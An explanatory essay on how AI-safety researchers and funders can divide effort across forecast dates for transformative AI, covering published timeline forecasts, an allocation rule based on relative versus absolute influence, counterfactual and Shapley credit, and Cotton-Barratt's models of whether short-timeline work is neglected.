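# Relative and absolute influence when prioritising across AI timeline scenarios

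## What is being decided, and why does the date of transformative AI matter to it?

People who try to make advanced AI go well have to plan without knowing when it will arrive. Some of their projects pay off within months and others only after a decade, so choosing almost any project means betting on when AI will arrive, even if the person choosing has not thought about it. Prioritising across AI timeline scenarios means making that bet deliberately, by setting out several possible arrival dates and dividing time or money between them. A researcher faces this problem when choosing a project, a foundation when choosing grants, and a field when its members want somebody to cover each scenario.

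Suppose a researcher can either spend two years on a technique for catching misbehaviour in the AI systems that companies run today, or start a research field that she expects to pay off in about ten years. If AI transforms the world in 2029, companies may be using the technique by then, while the field will have produced only some papers and a few partly trained students. If the change comes in 2040, the field will have had time to mature, but the technique may have gone out of date long before, because it relied on how AI systems worked in 2026. Which project is better therefore depends on when transformative AI arrives, which she doesn't know.

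### What the date is a date of

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, though authors set the threshold at different levels. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) sets a high one: AI that could take over the world if it pursued goals its makers did not intend, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, chose this threshold because it works as a deadline. Most plans need to produce results before then, and events will probably disrupt those that mature later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he called it "the deadline for alignment", the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

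In this field, "AI timelines" means a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI, or another named milestone, arrives. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, and the mode is the most likely year. The labels "short" and "long" mean little without years attached. Ord, citing an essay by Helen Toner, reports that before ChatGPT, people who said "short" meant something like 10 to 20 years, roughly what many people now call long.

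Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it could last months or decades. Many forecasters expect a fast takeoff to begin with the full automation of AI R&D, when AI systems can do all the research and engineering that produces better AI. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other things people mean by a timeline, including the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return may come before the arrival date and can matter more for planning.

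### How far apart the forecasts are

Ord's essay contains his own distribution and one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave his numbers in a reply under the essay. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of a standing panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting geopolitical events. Metaculus is a site that pools its users' predictions, and its figures below come from its list of questions on AGI (artificial general intelligence) as it stood in July 2026. The newest forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November.

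| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mode 2028, median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
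| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | About 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, with most of the panel agreeing that it exists | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI"; "first general AI system" | August 2028; October 2032 |
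| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher; AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028, both without a deliberate slowdown |

Some of the spread comes from forecasts using different milestones. Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human team with no AI. This is a narrower milestone than AI that can take over the world, and should come first. AI's effects can also come well after the capabilities that make them possible. Ord told Wiblin that a brilliant new system might still lack the experience that senior jobs demand, and he estimated the extra delay at six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

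Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. The AI Futures Project said in its August 2026 update that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, and that it had earlier been unclear about this. Anyone who thinks governments or companies may slow development would need to move those dates later before planning with them.

Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Kokotajlo's milestone is similar to the Institute's, and if anything harder to meet, because it requires parity with *top* experts. Both forecasts date from the first half of 2026, yet their medians are 20 years apart.

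### What changed in November 2026

Earlier in 2026 the AI Futures Project's dates had moved in smaller steps. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August the team reported little further change. Then on 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a report on the 11 weeks four of its researchers had spent inside Anthropic. They estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

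It is unclear how much one report should change anyone else's view. Lifland and colleagues support their forecast with several simple extrapolations, which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the methods use data about a single company. Outsiders also cannot check the central evidence, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary, according to Mother Jones (2026) in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* The article also reported that most people who fear AI takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Mowshowitz thinks the shift goes in the right direction but still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

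Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI and found it completing much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam and METR could both be right, because METR's estimate rests on well-specified tests at Anthropic, whereas Naam uses messy everyday work at other companies and has little Anthropic data. Nobody has published the data that would show which kind of measurement better tracks the work of inventing better AI.

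Recent track records, however, are a reason to discount the Institute's 2047 and 2050 dates somewhat. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. This evidence is limited, since a forecaster can underestimate progress over the next 18 months and still be right about the next 20 years if some hard obstacle lies near the end. Ord similarly points out that nobody knows how many layers of ability remain after the current one, even though AI keeps saturating benchmarks.

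### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that a sensible person should spread their probability widely across dates instead of holding either short or long timelines. He gives two main reasons. The first is that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree about the date, so anyone making a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that their peers see the matter more clearly. The second is that most of these people have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo is a leading proponent of short timelines, yet the 80% interval that Ord reports for him ran from the following year to some time after 2050. Ord also cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the combined forecasts had 80% intervals stretching from years to centuries.

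According to Ord, some of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Someone worried about catastrophe stresses that AI *could* transform the world within a few years, while a more conservative colleague replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution.

The first argument is only as strong as the claim that the disagreeing parties are equals. Greenblatt gives it less weight, saying that deferring to other experts does not move him much towards later dates and also raises his probability of very early ones. In November, a group of forecasters converged on 2027. I read this more as support for the argument than as an objection, judging by the group's record. In August, even its most aggressive model put under 4% on an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the team now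 infers from METR's report. If METR is right, the model was too confident in August. The new forecast still leaves a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts arrives in 2028 or later.

A wide probability distribution over arrival dates does not justify planning for whichever date is convenient. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve won't work either, because it probably won't resolve until the events are under way, when only the crudest responses will be left.

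### Why the likeliest period is a poor plan

Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term:

| Term | Chance that the milestone arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Transformative AI is most likely to arrive in the next term, but a plan made only for that term has a 65% chance of targeting the wrong period. If AI comes earlier (28%), the researcher's work will be only half done. If it comes later (37%), she will have passed up slower projects, such as the new field, that would have had time to grow.

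The most likely period can also change faster than a project can. Kokotajlo co-wrote the November forecast, and even the low end of its range, 35% before 2028, is higher than the 28% he had earlier given to the whole current term. Someone who had built a plan around 2029–2033 in March would have had to reconsider it by November, while someone who had spread their effort across periods would only have had to shift some of it.

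### The two questions

Greenblatt agrees with Ord that the distribution should be wide, but he thinks most people should focus on short timelines. Ord suspects that the field underrates work that needs five years or more. Their probabilities differ, but much of the dispute is over Greenblatt's view that effort achieves more in the early scenarios.

The researcher's choice therefore depends on how likely each scenario is and how much she can change in it. An unlikely scenario can deserve more of her time than a likely one if her work would make enough of a difference there. What matters for dividing her effort is her influence in one scenario relative to another. Forecasters have studied how likely the scenarios are using large surveys, prediction sites and models that they revise every few months. Influence has had far less study, and much of what exists is argument in essays and forum comments,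 with few numbers.

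## Which counts when effort is divided, absolute or relative influence?

The claim that relative influence should decide the division comes from a forum exchange. Kokotajlo (2020) posted *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. His timelines were getting shorter, and he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He asked what should lead people to favour plans for short or long timelines, apart from how likely each was.

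At the time, Kokotajlo was dividing his effort according to the probability he gave each scenario. For long timelines he mostly built up knowledge and other resources, and for short ones he added more direct work. In the LessWrong thread he wrote that short timelines probably deserved somewhat more weight than their probability alone would give them, because he expected to have more influence in them. One reason was that AI was more likely to be built in Asia the later it came, and he had much more influence in the West.

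A commenter objected that Kokotajlo's social influence looked negligible in both Asia and the West, and would matter only if their small community ended up with disproportionate influence over AI. Kokotajlo answered that "it's relative influence that matters, not absolute influence", so even if he could change very little anywhere, he should favour the scenarios in which he could change more.

The commenter then made a better objection. Kokotajlo had inferred the change in his own influence from the change in the influence of Americans in general. But one person's influence is such a small part of a country's that it can easily grow while the country's shrinks, just as GDP is a poor guide to one person's income. This objection concerns relative influence itself, because it casts doubt on Kokotajlo's evidence that his influence is higher in the early scenarios. He replied that his ideas reach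 the people who build AI through a chain of acquaintances, which is shorter and stronger in some scenarios than in others. This is the right kind of reply because it gives a reason for his own influence to follow the wider trend, but neither of them had any measurements.

### The rule for dividing effort

Suppose a researcher has X months of work to divide among several scenarios. She aims xᵢ months at scenario i, which has probability Pᵢ. Vᵢ is the value at stake in that scenario, meaning how much better a good outcome would be than a bad one. The function fᵢ(xᵢ) gives the change that her months make to the chance of a good outcome if scenario i is the real one. The expected good she does is the sum over all scenarios of

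Pᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

and the months must add up to X. If each extra month achieves a little less than the one before, she does the most good when

Pᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ

for every scenario that receives any of her time. Here fᵢ′ is her marginal influence, the change that one more month would make, and λ is a single number, the same for all these scenarios. The reason is simple: if another month would do more expected good in one scenario than in another, she could gain by moving a month across. She should spend no time on a scenario in which even the first month would do less good than λ.

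Multiplying every fᵢ by the same constant, say a thousandth, scales both sides of the equation equally, so the same division of months still satisfies it. This is Kokotajlo's point in mathematical form. Multiplying every Vᵢ by a constant makes no difference either, so she doesn't need to know how valuable the future is in absolute terms, only whether more is at stake in one scenario than in another.

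*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario is real. In the formula, the leverage of another month is Vᵢ fᵢ′(xᵢ).

Suppose an early scenario has a probability of 30% and a late one 70%, with equal value at stake in each. Another month of work would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.001 percentage points in the early scenario and by 0.0002 in the late one. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives 0.0003 and 0.00014, so the early scenario gets priority by about 2.1 to 1, although it is less than half as likely. If the work's influence were a thousand times larger in both scenarios, the products would be 0.3 and 0.14, and the ratio would still be about 2.1 to 1.

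This ratio compares the value of one more month in each scenario. It does not mean that she should spend 2.1 months on the early scenario for every month on the late one. The right split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the ratio is 2.1 to 1 when both scenarios have received equal effort, the shares come out as follows:

| How the effect grows with effort, in both scenarios | Early scenario's share | Late scenario's share |
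|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 100% | 0% |
| With the square root of effort | 82% | 18% |
| By the same amount with each doubling of effort | 68% | 32% |

In the last row, each share is proportional to probability times leverage. If leverage were equal in every scenario, the researcher would divide her time in proportion to probability, as Kokotajlo was doing when he asked his question. So weighting plans by credence can be right, but only if leverage is equal and returns diminish at this particular rate. If leverage were equal but returns did not diminish, she should put all her time into the more likely scenario.

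Real projects often help in more than one scenario. For example, researchers in 2040 may still learn something useful from a technique for catching misbehaviour in today's AI systems. To value such a project, a researcher multiplies the change it would make in each scenario by that scenario's probability and the value at stake, then adds the results. Multiplying all the changes by the same positive number doesn't alter the ranking of projects.

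Two people who agree about the probabilities can also be right to divide their time differently. Another participant in the thread expected to have little influence if AI came extremely soon, so they planned for timelines longer than four years. That plan may have been right for someone early in a career but wrong for a colleague who already had a senior job at an AI company.

### Where absolute size does matter

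The rule above assumes that the researcher will spend all her months on AI. Suppose she could instead work on preventing pandemics, and judges a month of that to be worth as much as a 0.0002-point increase in the chance of a good outcome from AI. This is less than the 0.0003 she could achieve in the early scenario but more than the 0.00014 she could achieve in the late one. She should therefore work on the early scenario until diminishing returns bring the value of another month down to 0.0002, then spend the rest of her time on pandemics and none on the late scenario. If her influence in both AI scenarios were a thousand times larger, she should give some time to each before turning to pandemics, whereas if it were a thousand times smaller, she should work on pandemics first.

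So absolute influence determines whether to do this work at all, and can also determine whether the weaker scenario gets any effort. The commenter's remark that Kokotajlo had negligible influence in every scenario would have been a good objection if Kokotajlo had been asking whether to work on AI rather than something else.

Some projects achieve nothing below a minimum scale. Imagine that a funder can choose between two projects, neither of which works unless somebody pays for the whole of it:

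- a $5 million project for the early scenario, which does 5 units of expected good
- a $2 million project for the late scenario, which does 1.5 units.

The early project does more good per dollar, but a funder with $2 million should still choose the late one. With $5 million the early project is better, and with $7 million the funder can pay for both. The choice here depends on the absolute size of the budget, but it would stay the same if both projects did a thousand times as much good.

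The equation with λ doesn't help this funder, because an extra dollar achieves nothing in either scenario until it completes a project. The funder has to compare whole projects, or combinations of them. Côté and Steuwer (2022) raise a related difficulty, which they call the problem of marginalism, in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. According to Côté and Steuwer, the movement's methods for assessing charities rest on an assumption about the size of the benefits that is false in many contexts.

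The ratio between two very small influences is also unreliable, because influences that small are hard to estimate. Suppose the researcher can estimate her influence in each scenario only to within 0.001 percentage points. If her estimates are 1 point and 0.2 points, the error barely affects the 5-to-1 ratio. If they are 0.001 and 0.0002 points, the ratio is still 5 to 1, but her influence in the early scenario could be zero, her influence in the late one could be the larger of the two, or her work in the late scenario could even do harm.

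Some errors cancel, however. She may not know how many people will act on her papers, but if the number would be about the same in both scenarios, it drops out when she divides one influence by the other. The main practical advantage of using ratios is that she can ignore unknowns that affect both scenarios equally and concentrate on those that don't, such as whether a company would have time to adopt her technique.

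If her influence in either scenario is uncertain, she should average the possible values before calculating the ratio. Suppose her influence is 0.001 points in the early scenario and either 0.0001 or 0.0019 in the late one, with equal probability. Her average influence in the late scenario is 0.001, so the two scenarios are level. If she instead calculates the ratio of early to late influence for each possibility, she gets 10 and about 0.5, and their average of about 5.3 wrongly favours the early scenario.

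### One's share of influence is something else

People also use "relative influence" to mean a person's share of influence compared with everyone else's. The commenter compared Kokotajlo's influence with other people's, while Kokotajlo compared his own influence across scenarios. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose that in the early scenario 100 equally productive researchers together raise the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point. Each accounts for 1% of the field's influence, or 0.01 points. In the late scenario, 1,000 equally productive researchers together raise the chance by 20 points, so each accounts for 0.1% of the field's influence, or 0.02 points. A researcher who compared only her shares would favour the early scenario by 10 to 1, although she would contribute twice as much in the late one. Being one of few people working on a scenario is a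 reason to choose it only if that makes her own work achieve more.

### Marginal, average and counterfactual influence

The last example divided the field's influence equally among its members, which gives an average. Someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal figure, which is what one more person would add given what everyone else does. Suppose the average researcher contributes 0.1 points in the early scenario, but the most useful jobs are already filled and a newcomer would add only 0.02. In the late scenario the average is 0.05, and a newcomer would add 0.04 because plenty of good problems remain. The newcomer would therefore add twice as much in the late scenario, even though the average contribution there is half as large.

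A funder large enough to pay for half the field needs to know how fast returns diminish over its whole budget, as well as the value of the next dollar, because its own spending will use up the best opportunities.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines counterfactual influence as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without them. For a person whose choice doesn't affect what anyone else does, this equals the marginal effect of their work. The two differ when other people respond, for instance because somebody else would have taken the job.

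Suppose the researcher could take a post in which she would do 60 units of good in the early scenario and 100 in the late one. In the early scenario, nobody else could fill the post in time. In the late scenario, a runner-up would fill it and do 90 units of good. Her counterfactual influence is therefore 60 in the early scenario and only 10 in the late one, although the work is more valuable in the late one. The late figure rises to 40 if the runner-up would do other work worth 30 units instead.

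Funders can also replace one another. Sempere gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. Without that money, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on bednets, which it instead spends on something half as valuable. The foundation's counterfactual impact is therefore $1 million, minus the $500,000 the department would have contributed, plus the $250,000 worth of good the department does elsewhere, or $750,000. Someone who funds work on an early scenario should make the same correction if another funder would have paid for part of it, subtracting that part and adding the value of what the other funder does with the money instead.

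### Shapley values as a rival way to assign credit

When several people contribute to one result, their counterfactual impacts can fail to add up to the whole. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at about the same time, so removing either man would have changed little. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of roughly zero, even though together they produced calculus. When every contributor is indispensable, each can claim the whole result, and the claims add up to more than the result itself.

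Sempere proposes using the Shapley value instead, a concept from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups can share what they produce together. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the participants could join. Suppose an organisation has a job that would produce 100 units of good, and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation adds 100 unless it joins first, when there is nobody yet to fill the job. It joins first in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 75, and the applicants get about 8.3 each. By the counterfactual measure, the organisation gets 100 and each applicant gets nothing.

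Shapley values always add up to the total, and equivalent participants always receive equal credit. Sempere argues that people who maximise them will make better decisions, with an example he credits to Rohin Shah. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund project P, which costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, or separately fund projects Q and R, which each cost $1,000 and do 10 units. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 if both give to P, compared with 10 if they fund Q and R. This makes P look better, even though it does 15 units of good in total and Q and R together do 20. The Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for Q and R, which correctly favours the separate projects.

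*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. This is too strong, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. If Alice also gives to P, the world gets 15 units of good. If she follows the Shapley values and gives to Q, it gets only 10, because P never reaches the $2,000 it needs. Alice should give to P, as her counterfactual impact indicates.

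Alice and Bob went wrong in the original example because each took the other's choice as fixed when they could have agreed on a plan. If they treat themselves as a single donor with $2,000, the counterfactual comparison is between 15 and 20, and it gives the right answer. Sempere notes that the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value when there is only one agent.

The same applies when a field divides its effort between timeline scenarios. Researchers who can coordinate should compare what the whole group would achieve under different divisions, and then decide who does what. A researcher who can't affect the others' plans should use her own marginal influence, taking account of anyone she would replace. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for deciding how much credit each contributor deserves.

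### MacAskill's definition of an influential time

Philosophers have discussed a similar comparison between periods of history. Derek Parfit claimed that we live during the "hinge of history", a uniquely important period for the future of humanity. To test this claim, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines a time's influence as the expected good a person can do then by directly spending a unit of resources. MacAskill wants to know whether people who care about the long-run future should spend their resources now or invest them for later, which also depends on the ratio of what a unit achieves now to what it achieves later.

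MacAskill adds that influence belongs to a particular person at a particular time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic may live in an extremely influential period but have no access to the opportunities that make it influential. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a "pivotal" time, but not an influential one. Similarly, a researcher may be sure that a late scenario would offer great opportunities and still have little influence over it today, because she can't yet tell what would help.

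Other people's better knowledge can be a reason to leave decisions to them. In MacAskill's example, using a unit of resources well would produce 1 unit of value. Someone has a 60% chance of using it well, while a person in the future would have an 80% chance. The first person should pass the resources on, even at a loss of up to 0.2 units of value.

MacAskill's definition can't be used directly in the allocation rule. Barring extinction, the present and the future will both happen, but only one timeline scenario will, so each scenario's influence has to be multiplied by its probability. He also deliberately excludes investment and counts only what resources achieve when somebody spends them. A month the researcher spends training students today may produce several months of work by 2040. That growth is part of her influence in the late scenario, and she would miss it if she asked only how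 much a month of work done in 2040 would achieve.

Another problem is that MacAskill's definition of influence leaves out diminishing returns. He equates influence with a scale factor in a model by the economist Philip Trammell, which measures how good the opportunities are at a given time. The model accounts for diminishing returns separately, but the good done by an extra dollar depends on both. Suppose the scale factor is twice as high in one period as in another, but people are already spending four times as much, and within each period every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. An extra dollar then does only half as much good in the period with the better opportunities. Someone dividing effort between timeline scenarios needs to know how much good an extra dollar would do in each, which means finding out how much other people are already spending on each. Mogensen (2022)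 also argues in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that the definition contains important unresolved ambiguities.

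## Is work aimed at short timelines more neglected?

People who expect to have more influence in the early scenarios usually argue that those scenarios are neglected, meaning that they get little effort compared with what they could use. The argument relies on diminishing returns. If transformative AI comes soon, the field will have had less time to prepare, so another month of work adds to a smaller total and achieves more. Later workers can't make up the difference, since someone who joins the field in 2032 can help with AI that arrives in 2040 but not with AI that arrived in 2029.

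In 2014 a commenter on Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) pointed out that AI might come in 10 years or in 50, and that most safety research would probably happen after the first 20. Anyone working in 2014 would therefore contribute a larger fraction of all the research if AI came in 10 years. But a larger fraction matters only if each month of work also achieves more. That requires diminishing returns, and how much more each month achieves depends on how fast returns fall.

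### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives the fullest mathematical version of the argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compares a "soon" scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives by 2035, with a "later" one, in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085. He asks whether work aimed at the soon scenario might be worth more, even though almost everyone at the time thought the later one was much more likely.

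He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. For example, it might take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years, with the true figure equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. In that case, another 10 person-years raise the field's chance of success by about 0.11 percentage points if it would otherwise do 1,000 in total, but by only 0.011 points if it would otherwise do 10,000. Under this kind of uncertainty, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of an extra month of work is inversely proportional to the total.

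Cotton-Barratt writes r for the total effort a scenario receives before AI arrives, including work already done, and n for how relevant today's work will turn out to be. With p for probability, and S and L for soon and later, the values v of a little extra work compare like this:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last fraction expresses the neglect argument. The later scenario is in the numerator because an extra month of work is worth less when other people do more.

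This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. His second model makes the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. Anyone who adds 1% to all the work done so far then makes the total 1% larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% larger is worth the same in 2030 as in 2070, so future effort drops out of the comparison. What remains is h, the amount of work people have already done, since a month is a bigger percentage of a small stock:

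v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Researchers at the institute supplied estimates of the four ratios.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

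With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario is worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one. The second gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so extra work on the later scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

These results are fragile. With the other medians fixed, the first model favours the soon scenario only if the later one will receive more than three times as much effort, and one of the five respondents put that ratio at 1.4. The second model favours the soon scenario if people have already done more than about 4.5 times as much work on the later one, and two of the five believed they had. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Someone who now thinks the two periods are equally likely would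 replace the probability ratio of 0.22 with 1, which gives 15 in the first model and 3 in the second. Both would then favour the soon scenario, although the other estimates are also 11 years old and may have changed.

Some evidence supports the growth that the second model assumes. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, started in 2015 by paying mainly for talent pipelines and young research centres. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes the benefits of that early work as compounding. A funder is not an independent judge of its own early grants, but the field did grow within about a decade. Money spent on growth in 2015 can therefore still help if AI arrives before 2035.

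Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither scenario is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. He recommended a portfolio of separate efforts, instead of ignoring one scenario or looking for a single strategy that handles both. Work on the soon scenario would be direct research, while work on the later one would aim largely at attracting more attention and researchers. He leaned weakly towards increasing work on the soon scenario, but wanted better estimates because replacing one colleague's numbers with another's could reverse the answer.

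### Five hundred people and two possible dates

The first model suits one person adding a little work to what everyone else is doing. A whole field also has to consider that its future members can work only on the scenarios that are left.

A hypothetical planner directs the only 500 people who will ever work on AI safety. AI will arrive in either 10 years or 20, with equal probability, and the planner wants to give both scenarios the same total amount of labour. To do this, the planner must assign everyone to the early scenario now, because if AI has not come after 10 years, all 500 people will spend the next decade on the late one. Each scenario will then have received 5,000 person-years. If the planner instead assigned 250 people to each scenario now, the late one would end up with 7,500 person-years and the early one with only 2,500.

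Equal labour may not do the most good, however. The following extension is an original illustration, not a published result. It gives the early scenario probability p and assumes that both scenarios have equal stakes and logarithmic returns. If x person-years go to the early scenario, the late one receives the remaining 5,000 − x from the first decade and 5,000 more from the second. The planner should choose x to maximise

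p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(10,000 − x)

and the answer is x = 10,000p. The early scenario should get a share p of all the labour available over *both* decades, up to the 5,000 person-years that exist in the first.

If p is 20%, this comes to 2,000 person-years, or 40% of the present workforce's effort, twice the scenario's probability. If the workforce doubles in the second decade, the figure rises to 3,000 person-years, or 60%. With that growth, everyone should work on the early scenario now if its probability is at least one third.

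These high shares are based on the assumption that later labour can perfectly replace present labour. It can't always do so, because some work has to start early to be useful. The table shows how the early scenario's share of present effort changes when this assumption is relaxed, with p still at 20%.

| Present person-years that one later person-year replaces | 500 people in the second decade | 1,000 people in the second decade |
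|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Half | 30% | 40% |
| One | 40% | 60% |

Even in the 40% plan, the late scenario receives 8,000 person-years and the early one 2,000. Neither is neglected, because moving a month of work from one to the other would not improve the plan. A smaller total does not by itself show that early scenarios are neglected. Whether they are neglected depends on how people are dividing their effort now, and nobody appears to have counted how much of the field's work targets each period.

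### Near scenarios are easier to aim at

Another argument for focusing on the early scenarios is that work on them can be better targeted. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to deal with it, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. In his example, someone who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer might later learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

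Ord was writing about when to do different kinds of work. The surveys he cited gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he recommended building up people and resources first and leaving most specific research until nearer the time. His observation favours early scenarios because someone working today on AI that arrives in 2029 is already near the time. Greenblatt, who compares short and long timelines directly, finds it easier to target work at short ones because less will have changed, and he expects people to reason better about events that feel close and concrete.

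A researcher planning for 2029 can name the companies likely to build advanced AI and study systems similar to the ones they will build. She also knows who holds many of the relevant government posts. For 2045 she would have to guess all of this, including whether AI will still work roughly as it does now.

In Cotton-Barratt's survey, the sooner scenario's median advantage from better aim was 1.5, compared with 10 from the difference in total effort, and one respondent thought that aim favoured the *later* scenario. The advantage from aim is probably larger today. His "soon" scenario covered 20 years, whereas people now compare scenarios two or three years away with ones in the 2040s, and those planning for short timelines can now experiment on systems that did not exist in 2015. But knowing who will build an AI system does not let an outsider affect it, so better aim is most useful to people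 who already have access.

Nearsightedness also makes later labour a better substitute for present labour. If a person-year of specific research on the late scenario is worth ten times as much in the second decade as in the first, the 500-person planner should put all present research into the early scenario whenever its probability is above about 9%. This would not hold for recruitment and training. Ord thought that labour spent on growth or setting a better direction could be worth ten times more if done early.

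### Have worried people crowded into the early scenarios?

The people most worried about AI often expect it soonest, and they may already be putting too much of their effort into short timelines. A September 2022 follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, an essay on choosing academia over industry, raised this possibility. It suggested that many people simply worked on whichever timelines seemed most likely to them, so short timelines might be less neglected than others assumed. It added that short timelines might be hopeless anyway and somewhat longer ones easier to influence.

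A commenter replied that if the safety community kept growing at its current pace, the total work done before AI arrives might be almost 1,000 times greater if AI arrives in 20 years than if it arrives in 5. That estimate is too high on most plausible assumptions, because it requires growth of about 57% a year for 20 years. By one count, the number of technical staff at AI safety organisations grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, the 20-year total would be about 28 times the 5-year total, which still supports the commenter's view that early scenarios will receive much less work overall.

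It does not settle whether the early scenarios are crowded now, though. In the 500-person example, if early AI has a 20% chance and later labour substitutes perfectly for present labour, the early scenario becomes overcrowded once it takes more than 40% of present effort. A field could pass that point and still do far more work on the late scenario over the following decades. The evidence that the field has passed it is mostly people's impressions. For instance, when the Effective Altruism Forum revived Ord's essay in January 2026, Clara Torres Latorre commented that people with short timelines dominated the discussion more than her own credence in their view would justify.

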